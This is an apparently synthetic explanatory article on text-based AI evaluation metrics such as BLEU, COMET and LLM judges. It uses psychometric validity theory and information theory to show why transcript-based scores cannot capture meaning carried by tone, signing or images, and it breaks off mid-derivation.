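# Text-Based Evaluation Metrics and the Meaning They Cannot Measure

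## How text metrics score an output, and what they never receive

A text-based evaluation metric scores the output of an AI system by comparing it, as text, with other text. Engineers first built such metrics for speech recognition and for translation between written languages. Researchers now use the same metrics, or variants of them, for systems that translate speech or sign language, describe pictures and videos, or answer people aloud. In these tasks, part of the meaning can lie outside the words, in a tone of voice, a raised eyebrow or an object on the screen, and a comparison of texts may miss it. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a score measures the quality its users care about.

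Automatic scores exist because human judges are slow and expensive. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) introduced BLEU, which became the standard metric of translation research. They pointed out that a human evaluation could take weeks or months, while developers needed to test daily changes to their systems. They offered BLEU ("bilingual evaluation understudy") as a stand-in for skilled judges when results are needed quickly or often.

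### References and word overlap

Most older metrics need a reference, a text that a person has written or approved as a correct answer. In speech recognition, the reference is an exact transcript. In translation, it is usually a professional translator's work, and in image captioning, it is a sentence by someone who looked at the picture.

Word error rate, the usual metric for speech recognition, counts the smallest number of edits that turn the reference into the system's output:

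WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words and N the length of the reference in words. Suppose the reference is "I really love this place" and the system outputs "I really loved place". The system substituted "loved" for "love" and deleted "this", so its word error rate is 2/5, or 40%. Because insertions also count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

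This works for transcripts because a recording has roughly one correct transcript. Papineni and colleagues adapted the idea for translation, where a sentence has many correct versions. Their metric, BLEU, counts how many n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in the output also occur in at least one reference. Repeating a matching word can inflate a plain count. If the reference is "The cat is on the mat", the output "the the the the the the the" has a plain precision of 7/7, because every word in it occurs in the reference. BLEU therefore clips the count of each n-gram at the largest number of times it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in this reference, so the precision falls to 2/7. For a whole test set, the clipped precision pₙ is the sum of the clipped counts divided by the total number of n-grams in the output.

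Very short outputs pose another problem. Against three references of 16 to 18 words, the output "of the" has perfect precision for single words and for pairs. BLEU corrects for this with a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the output length c and the reference length r (where there are several references, the length closest to the output's):

BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

BLEU = BP × exp(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + … + w_N log p_N)

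The standard version uses N = 4 and sets every weight to 1/4, so the second factor is the geometric mean of the four precisions. For "of the", the brevity penalty alone is e^(−7), or about 0.0009.

One of the paper's examples is a good 18-word translation of a Chinese sentence. The three references together contain 17 of its 18 single words, 10 of its 17 word pairs, 7 of its 16 three-word runs and 4 of its 15 four-word runs. The closest reference also has 18 words, so there is no brevity penalty, and BLEU comes to about 0.50. A clumsy translation of the same sentence shares no three-word run with any reference, so it scores zero.

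A good translation can score 0.50 without any error in the arithmetic, because few outputs reach 1 unless they are identical to a reference. A human translator in the 2002 experiments scored 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two. Papineni and colleagues warned that scores for single sentences often differ from human judgments, but said that BLEU needs to match those judgments only on average over a test set. The formula does not use the source, which is the sentence or recording that the system had to translate.

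### Learned metrics and automatic judges

Metrics that count shared words give lower scores to legitimate rewordings. In *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation*, Yazdani, Hamidullah and colleagues (2025) used a language model to paraphrase the outputs of four systems that translate signed German weather forecasts into text. The strongest system's BLEU score fell from 28.2 to 12.7 on the commonly used 0-to-100 scale. Its score on BLEURT, a learned metric, rose slightly, from 0.597 to 0.604.

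Learned metrics use neural networks that turn text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. BLEURT encodes the output together with the reference and is trained to predict the ratings that people give. COMET, which appeared in 2020, takes the source text as well as the output and the reference, and is trained on human ratings from past translation competitions.

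A variant called COMETKiwi drops the reference and scores a translation from the source and output alone, which makes it a form of quality estimation. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (Züfle, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how metrics of this type work. An encoder that receives only written text produces one vector, s, for the source and another, h, for the output. The metric then joins h, s, the absolute difference |h − s| and the element-by-element product of h and s into one long vector, which a small network maps to a single number.

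The text-only automatic judge is a general-purpose language model with instructions to grade. With GEMBA, a widely used prompt, the model gives a score from 0 to 100, with or without a reference. With another, G-Eval, the model works through a list of criteria before scoring. The method can be simple. In *Pterodactyl*, an entry in a 2026 competition for translation metrics, Garland and Berger (2026) prompt OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to rate each segment of a translation without a reference, and they do not require it to list errors or justify its rating.

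### Testing a metric against correct answers and human ratings

Two statistics carry most of the evidence on whether a metric works. Pairwise accuracy applies when each test item comes with one correct and one incorrect output:

PA = (number of pairs in which the correct output scores higher) / (number of pairs)

For example, a metric might give four pairs of outputs these scores, with the correct output first: 0.81 and 0.74; 0.66 and 0.70; 0.58 and 0.58; 0.90 and 0.62. The metric gets the first and last pairs right and the second wrong. Züfle and colleagues count ties as errors, so the third is wrong too, and pairwise accuracy is 2/4, or 50%. Random scores without ties would also average 50%. A metric that gave every output the same score would get 0%, so a result far below 50% may come from many ties as well as from scoring wrong outputs higher. Researchers also use "pairwise accuracy"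 to mean the share of system pairs that a metric and human raters put in the same order.

Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), applies when people have rated several outputs. It takes every possible pair of outputs and subtracts the pairs on which metric and raters disagree from those on which they agree:

τ = (C − D) / P

C is the number of pairs that the raters and the metric rank in the same order, D is the number they rank in opposite order, and P is the total number of pairs. Suppose raters give four translations 90, 70, 60 and 30 points, and a metric gives them 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. Five of the six pairs are in the same order and only the middle two translations are reversed, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. τ ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

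The version called τ_b adjusts for ties by dividing C − D by the square root of (P − T₁)(P − T₂), where T₁ is the number of pairs tied in the human ratings and T₂ is the number tied in the metric's scores. If the metric had given both middle translations 0.7, there would be five agreements, no disagreements and one tie, and τ_b would be 5/√(6 × 5), or about 0.91.

In practice, values are much lower. On recorded conference talks translated into German and Chinese, Züfle and colleagues measured an average τ_b of 0.346 for COMETKiwi, even with human transcripts as its source text. Ties aside, the metric ranked about two pairs in three the same way the raters did.

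### From BLEU to the judges of 2026

Cettolo, Gaido and colleagues (2025) report in *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* that BLEU was the most widely used translation metric for two decades. Researchers turned to learned metrics after repeated evidence that BLEU ranked systems differently than human evaluators did. In recent years IWSLT, the main annual speech translation competition, has replaced BLEU with COMET for its official rankings. Sign language translation has changed more slowly, and Yazdani and colleagues still describe BLEU and ROUGE, another overlap metric, as the usual choices there.

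The change has not brought steady improvement. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared 48 metrics with human ratings at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. The table gives results for six of them, averaged over 14 language pairs. The system figures use soft pairwise accuracy, which accounts for how statistically certain each difference between two systems is. The segment figures show how well a metric orders different translations of the same passage.

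| Metric | Takes a reference | Takes the source text | Agreement on systems | Agreement on segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | yes | no | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| chrF (overlap of characters) | yes | no | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore (similarity of embeddings) | yes | no | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| COMET-22 | yes | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | no | yes | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | no | yes | 0.849 | 0.489 |

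The language model was best at distinguishing good systems from bad ones, while the old overlap metrics did better on individual passages. Lavie and colleagues had no firm explanation for the overlap metrics' strong results, though they noted that the passages were longer and harder than in earlier years.

Reference-free judges have gained ground since then. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Cohere report a GEMBA score first when comparing their new translation model with others. They also used a language model's grades as the reward during part of its training, so the model may not learn what the judge cannot detect. References were optional in the 2026 metrics competition, and the organisers planned to produce them by correcting machine translations or selecting among synthetic ones (WMT, 2026). The competition still tests every metric against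 human ratings, which also decide the ranking of translation systems. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) gave an automatic ranking only as a stopgap until the human results arrived.

### The channels of a message

Speech carries a message through at least two channels, the words and the prosody, which is the pitch, timing, loudness and stress of the voice. *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?* (Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the echo question "You're leaving already?" Without the question mark, only intonation shows that it is a question.

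Signers use their hands, face, mouth and posture together. In American Sign Language, raised eyebrows can turn a statement into a yes-or-no question without any change in the hand signs.

When a presenter in a video says "this one is better" while pointing at a lamp, only the picture shows what "this one" is. A translator into French needs to know what the object is to choose between masculine and feminine forms. *Beyond Words Alone* (2026) tested the effect of adding images on *Culture-MMT*, a set of 498 translation problems that depend on cultural knowledge. It reports that 72.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's translations were valid when the model received only the text, and 81.1% when it also received the image, so the text was enough for most items.

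### One transcript, two meanings

Yadavalli and colleagues use the sentence "I really love this place!" to show how little a transcript may reveal about what a speaker means. One hotel guest might say it to a voice assistant with obvious pleasure, and another might say it in a flat, sour voice while looking at a broken shower. "Glad you like it. Would you like to stay another night?" would suit the happy guest, but a better reply to the unhappy one would be "I'm sorry. Shall I ask for a different room?"

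Now let a text-only judge grade the replies. Write a₁ for the sincere recording, a₂ for the sarcastic one and T for the step that turns a recording into a transcript. Both recordings contain the same words, so T(a₁) = T(a₂). The judge's score m depends only on the transcript and the reply y, and therefore

m(T(a₁), y) = m(T(a₂), y) for every reply y.

If the cheerful reply gets 90 points after the sincere remark, it also gets 90 after the sarcastic one. A judge that samples its answers may return 88 on one run and 91 on the next, but the speaker's tone of voice doesn't cause that difference. A better language model can't recover the distinction between the two remarks, because the transcript doesn't contain it.

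The argument also implies that the judge's pairwise accuracy on such pairs cannot exceed 50%. If it scores one reply higher, it does so for both guests, so its ranking is right for one and wrong for the other. A tie counts as wrong for both. Züfle and colleagues measured 50.0% accuracy for COMETKiwi in all three target languages of ContraProST, a test set in which the correct translation depends on how the speaker says the words.

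The result holds only if everything else the metric receives is also the same. Some sentences reveal their tone in writing. Yadavalli and colleagues give the example "Wow, the dog smells amazing after rolling around in the garbage!", which hardly anyone would take as praise. Earlier conversation can also reveal tone, so a transcript of the whole exchange may be enough if the guest has just complained about the shower. If a person who heard the recordings writes a different reference reply for each guest, a reference-based metric can give different scores, because the references reflect each guest's tone of voice.

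### Four ways in which meaning goes unmeasured

A metric may never receive the source. BLEU compares only the output and the reference. COMET also takes the source, but only as text, so evaluators of speech translation must find a substitute for the recording. Cettolo and colleagues tested automatic transcripts and back-translations, in which a machine translates the reference back into the speaker's language. Across two benchmarks with 79 language pairs, transcripts were the more reliable substitute as long as their word error rate stayed below 20%. Both substitutes give the metric words without the speaker's voice. Audio can be left out even when it is available. At WMT25, the translation task supplied audio and screenshots for some of its material, but the metrics competition released only text.

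Evaluators can also lose information on the output side, when they turn a system's speech or signing into text before scoring it. For speech, they often run a speech recogniser over the reply and compare the transcript with a reference. For signing, they can have a second model translate the animation back into written language. A warm apology and a bored one then get the same score if their words are the same. This can happen even if the metric has full access to the user's original recording.

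Sometimes the reference lacks information from a video or image that accompanied the source text. For *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) built machine-made references for 3,277 documents from the 2026 WMT translation task, 2,706 of which came with a video or screenshot. The translating models never received the video or screenshot, although some runs included a short written description of it. Human raters judged the competing translations against the video or screenshot. Suppose a post contains the word "bat" and its screenshot shows an animal. If the reference uses the German word for the sports equipment, a system that uses the picture to choose the right word loses points. References by human translators can have the same gap if the translators worked from a transcript.

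Finally, a metric may receive the channel but not use it. Züfle and colleagues used ContraProST to test BLASER and SpeechQE, two metrics that take the source recording as input. BLASER scored between 51.0% and 51.5%, about the same as chance, and SpeechQE scored between 20.0% and 38.2%.

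## What psychometrics requires before a score counts as a measurement

A metric that ignores the speaker's voice is flawed only if the voice is part of what people want to measure. A transcript is enough to check whether a system delivered the right words, but it may not be enough to judge how well it communicates in speech. Psychometrics, the theory of psychological testing, has dealt with similar problems since the 1950s, because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly to check a test score. Psychologists call such qualities constructs. They have rival accounts of what makes a score a valid measure of a construct, and whether a transcript-based score is a valid measure of spoken communication depends on which account is used.

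### A construct in a network of laws

Early testers usually validated a test by comparing its scores with a criterion, such as later job performance, or by showing that its questions fairly sampled a subject. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how to validate a test when no criterion or list of contents is good enough.

In Cronbach and Meehl's example, a test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) That is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because X might measure academic ambition instead. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of a student's tenseness and 0.68 with an existing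 anxiety scale. X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

These findings support the anxiety reading because a theory of anxiety predicts them. Cronbach and Meehl call such a theory a nomological network, a set of interlocking laws that connect constructs to each other and to observable things. The construct gets its meaning from its place in the network. If a prediction fails, the test, the theory or both may be at fault.

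A network for spoken communication would include the law that listeners can interpret the same words differently when the tone changes. A valid measure should then give a lower score to a system that answers a sarcastic remark as if it were sincere. A transcript-based score can't do this if the sarcastic remark and a sincere one have the same transcript. Cronbach and Meehl accept this kind of mathematical argument as evidence against a test. They cite "empathy" tests, in which a judge briefly observes a person and then predicts that person's answers to a questionnaire. An analysis of the scoring formula showed that the scores depended on several traits of the judge that affect how the judge sees anyone, so the scores didn't prove that the judge could understand a particular person.

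The transcript score may still capture part of the construct. Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate a test's degree of validity, which they defined as the share of the variation in scores that comes from the construct. Suppose a theory treats creativity as independent of knowledge, but a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the test's reliable variation does not come from creativity, and at most 84% does. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, squaring that correlation gives a tentative lower bound of 36%.

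This depends on people accepting the same network. If one person uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the second but not the first. Similarly, an engineer who thinks spoken communication means getting the words across has no reason to reject a transcript score.

### Messick's two threats to validity

Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service, an American test developer, defined validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores (*Validity of Psychological Assessment*, 1995). On this view, validity is a property of what people take a score to mean, not of the test itself. Messick had already noted in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) that validity is a matter of degree and that new findings can change the judgement.

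Messick named two threats to validity and thought both affect every assessment to some extent. One is construct underrepresentation, which means that a test leaves out an important part of the construct. A transcript-based score has this problem if its users treat it as a measure of spoken communication, because the transcript leaves out the voice.

Construct-irrelevant variance is reliable variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. It can make a test too hard for some people, as when difficult reading passages in a test of subject knowledge lower the scores of poor readers. Transcript scores can have the same flaw. If evaluators use a speech recogniser to transcribe the replies of two voice assistants, and it often mistranscribes one of the voices, that assistant loses points even if human listeners understand every word.

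Irrelevant variance can also make a test too easy. One of Messick's examples is a reading test with a passage that some pupils already know well. The previous section's remark that a dog "smells amazing" after rolling in garbage would similarly be too easy in a test of whether a system can hear sarcasm, because the system could recognise the sarcasm from the words alone.

What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Messick observes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to mathematical knowledge but is part of "mathematical power" as American mathematics teachers define it. Similarly, clear pronunciation is relevant to a speech translator's quality only if people listen to its output rather than read it as subtitles.

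Messick also included the social consequences of testing in construct validity. *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (Messick, 1979) had treated the adequacy of a measure as a scientific question and the appropriateness of its use as an ethical one. By 1995 Messick placed both under construct validity, but harm counted against a test's validity only if it came from underrepresentation or irrelevant variance. If a hospital chooses a telephone assistant for its transcript score and the assistant then answers frightened callers cheerfully, the harm counts because the score left out tone of voice. If the score correctly shows that the assistant performs badly in Portuguese and the hospital responds by closing its Portuguese line, Messick would call the harm a problem of social policy.

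### Kane's chain from score to decision

Messick's account is hard to apply in practice because almost any fact about a test can bear on its meaning. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that testers had plenty of advice on how to collect evidence but very little on which evidence to collect. He compared them to a pilot who has lost his radio and compass but tells the passengers that a tailwind is helping them make excellent time. Without that guidance, testers tend to collect whatever evidence is convenient.

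Kane's remedy has two steps. The tester first writes down the interpretive argument, which is the full chain of reasoning from the score to a conclusion or decision. The tester then builds a validity argument by checking the assumptions in that chain, and in particular the doubtful ones. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, divides the chain into four inferences. Suppose a company wants to release a voice assistant because it averaged 85 out of 100 on the transcripts of 500 test conversations. The chain would be:

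1. Scoring: the company turns each conversation into a number, on the assumption that the transcript keeps everything important.
2. Generalisation: it treats the average over 500 conversations as the assistant's level on all conversations of that kind.
3. Extrapolation: it assumes that callers in daily life will get the same quality as the people in the test.
4. Implications: it concludes that 85 is good enough for release.

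Another 5,000 conversations would strengthen the second inference but not the first. According to *Validation of educational assessments*, another guide to the framework, scoring assumes that a score adequately captures the key aspects of a performance. If tone is a key aspect, that assumption is false, and a more precise average doesn't make it true. The company could still defend a narrower conclusion, for instance that the assistant usually gives correct opening hours.

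### An attribute that causes the scores

The psychologists Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) thought that validity theory had become too complicated. In *The Concept of Validity*, they proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and if variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. In *Validity and Truth*, they write that a test is valid for an attribute exactly when it is true that its scores measure that attribute. A test can therefore be valid before anyone has evidence that it is.

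On this account, researchers should study how the attribute affects the scores. Correlations with other attributes are irrelevant. As the example of the two hotel guests showed, a transcript score doesn't change when only the speaker's tone does, so it doesn't measure any response to tone.

Borsboom and colleagues disagree with Cronbach and Meehl about cases where words and tone go together. Suppose every furious caller in a set of recordings also uses furious words. Transcript scores might then correlate strongly with listeners' judgements of how well an assistant handled the caller's mood. Cronbach and Meehl would count that correlation as some support for the score, at least until a contrary result turned up. Borsboom and colleagues would say it does not make the score a measure of response to tone, and the correlation could disappear once some callers expressed their fury in polite words.

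On the causal account, it is harder to tell whether the score measures spoken communication as a whole. If spoken communication is one real ability that affects both word choice and tone, it causes some of the variation in transcript scores. But if "spoken communication" is only a label for several separate skills, there is no single attribute to measure. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, argues that tests can be valid in Borsboom's sense only if some version of scientific realism is true. Scientific realism is roughly the view that successful theories describe real things, including some nobody can observe directly.

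### Does validity belong to the test or to its use?

Suppose a broadcaster uses a transcript score to choose a system for captioning live interviews, and a crisis helpline uses the same score to choose an assistant that can talk to distressed callers. Messick and Kane would judge the two uses separately, and the score may be valid for captioning but not for the helpline.

Borsboom and colleagues treat validity as a property of the test. If the score measures how accurately a system delivers words, it also measures that when the helpline uses it. In that case, the helpline has a valid measure of the wrong attribute, and its managers have made a bad decision.

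If validity belongs to the test, a developer can validate a metric for an attribute once and others can rely on the result. But if validity belongs to the use, the helpline needs its own evidence, even when the metric has a long record elsewhere. Borsboom and other critics of the second view object that it mixes measurement with ethics and makes validity so broad that nobody can say where it has been established.

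The use-based view fits the history of text metrics better, because calling a metric "validated" without saying for what use hides the move from written output to speech and signing. But the causal account offers an easy first check, since an evaluator can often trace the data through a metric to see whether a channel can affect the score at all.

### Agreement between methods

Developers often support a new metric by showing that it agrees with an older one. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which helps show whether such agreement is evidence that two measures capture the same trait. A researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and puts all the correlations in one table. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree, which is convergent validity. They should also agree more closely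 than measures of different traits do, which is discriminant validity.

In the invented example below, an automatic judge reads transcripts of 200 spoken replies, and a panel of people listens to the recordings. Both rate each reply for content (whether it answers the request) and tone (whether it suits the caller's mood). The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations between two rounds of rating by the same method.

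| | Judge: content | Judge: tone | Listeners: content | Listeners: tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: content | (0.90) | | | |
| Judge: tone | 0.80 | (0.88) | | |
| Listeners: content | 0.65 | 0.55 | (0.85) | |
| Listeners: tone | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | (0.80) |

The judge and the listeners agree fairly well on content (0.65) but hardly at all on tone (0.15). The judge's tone ratings correlate much more strongly with the listeners' content ratings (0.55) and with the judge's own content ratings (0.80), so they are mostly a second rating of the words. Their high reliability (0.88) shows only that the judge gives similar ratings each time.

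The content ratings have a weakness too. Campbell and Fiske wanted two methods' ratings of one trait to correlate more strongly than one method's ratings of different traits. Here the content ratings correlate at 0.65 across methods, while content and tone correlate at 0.80 within one method. The listeners' ratings of content and tone correlate at only 0.30, so the two aren't that closely related in the replies themselves. Much of the 0.80 is probably method variance, which comes from the way of measuring and not from the traits.

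A small model shows why two text metrics can agree without measuring spoken communication well. Let the quality q of a spoken reply be the sum of the quality of its words, w, and the quality of its vocal delivery, v. Two metrics see only the words, and each adds an error of its own:

q = w + v

m₁ = w + e₁ and m₂ = w + e₂

If all these parts vary independently, with a variance of 1 for w and for v and 0.25 for each error, the metrics correlate with each other at 1/1.25 = 0.80, and each correlates with q at 1/√(1.25 × 2), or about 0.63. If delivery matters more, so that v has a variance of 4, each metric's correlation with q drops to 1/√(1.25 × 5) = 0.40. The metrics still correlate with each other at 0.80, because that correlation doesn't depend on v.

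The problem gets worse if both metrics use the same automatic transcript, because its mistakes affect both scores. If v again has a variance of 1 and the shared error adds a variance of 0.25, the agreement between the metrics rises to 1.25/1.5, or about 0.83, while the correlation of each with q falls from 0.63 to 1/√(1.5 × 2), or about 0.58. In real speech, words and delivery usually aren't independent. A text metric does better when kind words tend to come in a kind voice, but comparing it with another text metric won't show how much better.

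### What 445 benchmarks do about validity

AI researchers have recently begun to check their own tests against these standards. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed benchmarks for language models. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a collection of mathematics problems and their answers. The researchers started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, then narrowed these to 2,189 by keyword and to 522 using a language model. Twenty-nine experts then selected 445 articles and answered a list of questions about each.

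Of these articles, 78.2% defined the construct to be measured, but 47.8% of the definitions concerned a contested concept, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Material was chosen entirely for convenience in 12.3% and partly for convenience in another 27.0%. Exact matching against a correct answer was the most common scoring method and was used at least partly in 81.3%. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured its construct.

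Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the phenomenon.
2. Measure that phenomenon and nothing else.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test items in training.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Justify the benchmark's validity.

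Two items in the checklists that accompany these recommendations apply well to transcript-based scores. The first is to name any aspects of the phenomenon that the benchmark excludes, which for a transcript would include tone. The second is to check any automatic processing of outputs for accuracy and bias, which includes a speech recogniser that prepares replies for scoring. In a worked example, Bean and colleagues find that GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, is generally valid for mathematics at that level, but they want more clarity where people read its scores as evidence of logical reasoning. Reading a transcript score as evidence of good communication goes beyond what was tested in much the same way.

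The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 articles, and their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also excluded benchmarks that companies released without peer review. More importantly here, it excluded benchmarks that required audio or video, so it has no figures on how often evaluators of speech and signing systems check validity.

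### Networks for the abilities of language models

Bean and colleagues offer practical advice without choosing between theories of validity. Freiesleben (2026) sides with Cronbach and Meehl in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. When people hear that a model can "reason", they expect it to have the other abilities that go with reasoning in people. Freiesleben argues that a benchmark score justifies such a claim only within a theory of how those abilities relate.

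He rejects the causal account because it would require proof that reasoning exists inside a model as a real attribute. Researchers who study models' internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. He criticizes Messick and Kane for focusing on the conclusions people draw from scores and saying less about what the construct is.

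In Freiesleben's procedure, researchers specify which tasks make up an ability and how that ability relates to others before they write any tests. For reasoning, he starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. Reasoning then consists of narrower tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism, and should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. Researchers build and check a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a score for the ability, and test whether the correlations across many models match the specification. If they don't, either the benchmarks or the specification must change.

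That last step is known to be difficult, since a mismatch doesn't show which of the two is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is less mature. He also considers Borsboom's objection that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". He replies that if a causal structure exists, it should produce systematic correlations, so a network that fits the data has at least met a necessary condition.

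Psychology's own record is a reason for doubt. Schimmack reports in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with such networks, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. Freiesleben expects this to be easier with language models, because researchers can give one model any number of tests. But more tests don't help if they all use the same method. A network made entirely of written benchmarks could fit its data perfectly and contain no information about the voice.

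### Estimating abilities from many scores

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects to starting from a theory of human abilities because a model's test results depend heavily on its number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), while people's results don't follow from their size. Kearns also reports that Ilić and Gignac had earlier tried to fit abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory to the results of 591 models. They could not get an acceptable fit and ended up with a general factor that affected every test. Freiesleben allows for such an outcome, since he thinks the network for language models may come to differ from the human one.

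Kearns works from the data upwards. The usual statistical tool is the latent factor model, which treats a set of observed scores x as the product of a few hidden abilities f, plus error:

x = Lf + e

The matrix L records how strongly each test depends on each ability. Kearns adds the size of the model and calls the result the structured capabilities model:

B′ = L[w log n] + E

B′ contains the benchmark scores, transformed to allow for guessing and S-shaped growth, n is the number of parameters, w describes how size affects each ability, and E is error. The data come from 4,395 models tested on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks.

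In an ordinary factor model, one dominant ability accounted for 72% of the variation the tests had in common. Kearns regards it as mainly a stand-in for size. In the structured model, there were three main abilities, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was strongest in simple counting and parsing, the second in tasks that need some feeling for meaning, such as spotting sarcasm, and the third in tasks with many steps.

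Kearns's comparisons weaken the case for adding size. When he transformed the scores without including size, he got nearly the same three abilities, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation seems to have removed the dominant factor. Including size improved two indices that reward simple models and slightly worsened the measures of overall fit.

He also tested whether the estimated abilities predicted results on a set of questions left out of the analysis. The mean squared error was 1.156 for the structured model and 1.473 for a method based on principal components, a standard way to compress many scores into a few. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single set of questions.

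Kearns acknowledges that the analysis is exploratory, that it can't establish causes and that all the questions are multiple choice. The questions are also all written. Snarks, the set on sarcasm, depends strongly on the second ability, but a model could score well on it without being able to hear sarcasm in a voice. A statistical model can find only abilities that affect the scores in its data, and none of these scores depends on sound.

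## Measuring how much the voice adds to the words

The previous section modeled a spoken reply using invented numbers for how much the voice matters. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, offers a way to estimate such numbers from recordings. It also sets a limit on what a transcript-based score can detect.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a feature Y, such as whether a remark is sarcastic, is the average uncertainty about it before anyone has read or heard the remark:

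H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over the possible values of Y, and the result is in bits. If half the remarks in a collection are sarcastic, the entropy is 1 bit, as for a fair coin toss. If only one in ten is sarcastic, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, because "sincere" is usually the right guess.

The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains after someone has seen X, which could be a transcript or a recording. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

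MI(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Suppose that half the remarks are sarcastic, and that the transcript T is enough to tell whether a remark is sarcastic in one case out of ten but gives no information in the other nine. The remaining uncertainty is 0.9 bits, so the transcript carries 0.1 bits about sarcasm. If the recording A is enough in four cases out of ten, it carries 0.4 bits.

Conditional mutual information measures what the recording adds for someone who already has the transcript:

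MI(Y; A | T) = H(Y | T) − H(Y | A, T)

Because a recording contains the speaker's words, this equals MI(Y; A) − MI(Y; T), or 0.3 bits in the example.

### The limit on a transcript score

Let M be a score that an evaluator computes from the transcript alone. There are two ways to split up what the transcript and the score together reveal about sarcasm:

MI(Y; T, M) = MI(Y; T) + MI(Y; M | T) = MI(Y; M) + MI(Y; T | M)

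For someone who has the transcript, the score adds no information about sarcasm, even if the judge that produced it answers partly at random. MI(Y; M | T) is therefore zero. Since mutual information is never negative,

MI(Y; M) = MI(Y; T) − MI(Y; T | M) ≤ MI(Y; T)

By the data processing inequality, no score based on the transcripts in the example can carry more than 0.1 bits of information about sarcasm, however good the language model behind it. For the two hotel guests who used identical words, the limit is zero.

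The limit applies to everything a metric receives, so T must include the earlier conversation if the judge also reads it. The assistant's reply can also carry information about tone, because an assistant that detects a sour voice may apologise. But this information doesn't help a judge check the reply, since an assistant that apologises to everyone would produce the same text.

### Sarcasm, emotion and questions

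*Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text* (Wolf, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) measured how much information prosody and text share. This overlap doesn't show how much the voice adds or what the added information is about, so Yadavalli and colleagues chose three features of meaning and estimated how much text and audio reveal about each.

For sarcasm, Yadavalli and colleagues used MUStARD, a set of 690 short clips from television comedies such as *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*, half of them sarcastic. Two graduate students labelled the clips after watching the video, and a third person settled disagreements, according to *Towards Multimodal Sarcasm Detection* by Castro, Hazarika and colleagues (2019). For emotion, Yadavalli and colleagues used MSP-Podcast, a large collection of podcast speech with ten emotion labels. They made the question set themselves by cutting podcasts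 into sentences, labelling those with a question mark in the transcript as questions, and then removing the punctuation. About half of the 19,225 sentences were questions.

The entropy of the labels comes from counting them. Conditional entropy is harder, because nobody knows the true probability that a given sentence is sarcastic. Yadavalli and colleagues trained classifiers to predict that probability and calculated their cross-entropy on n test items:

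H_θ(Y | X) = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

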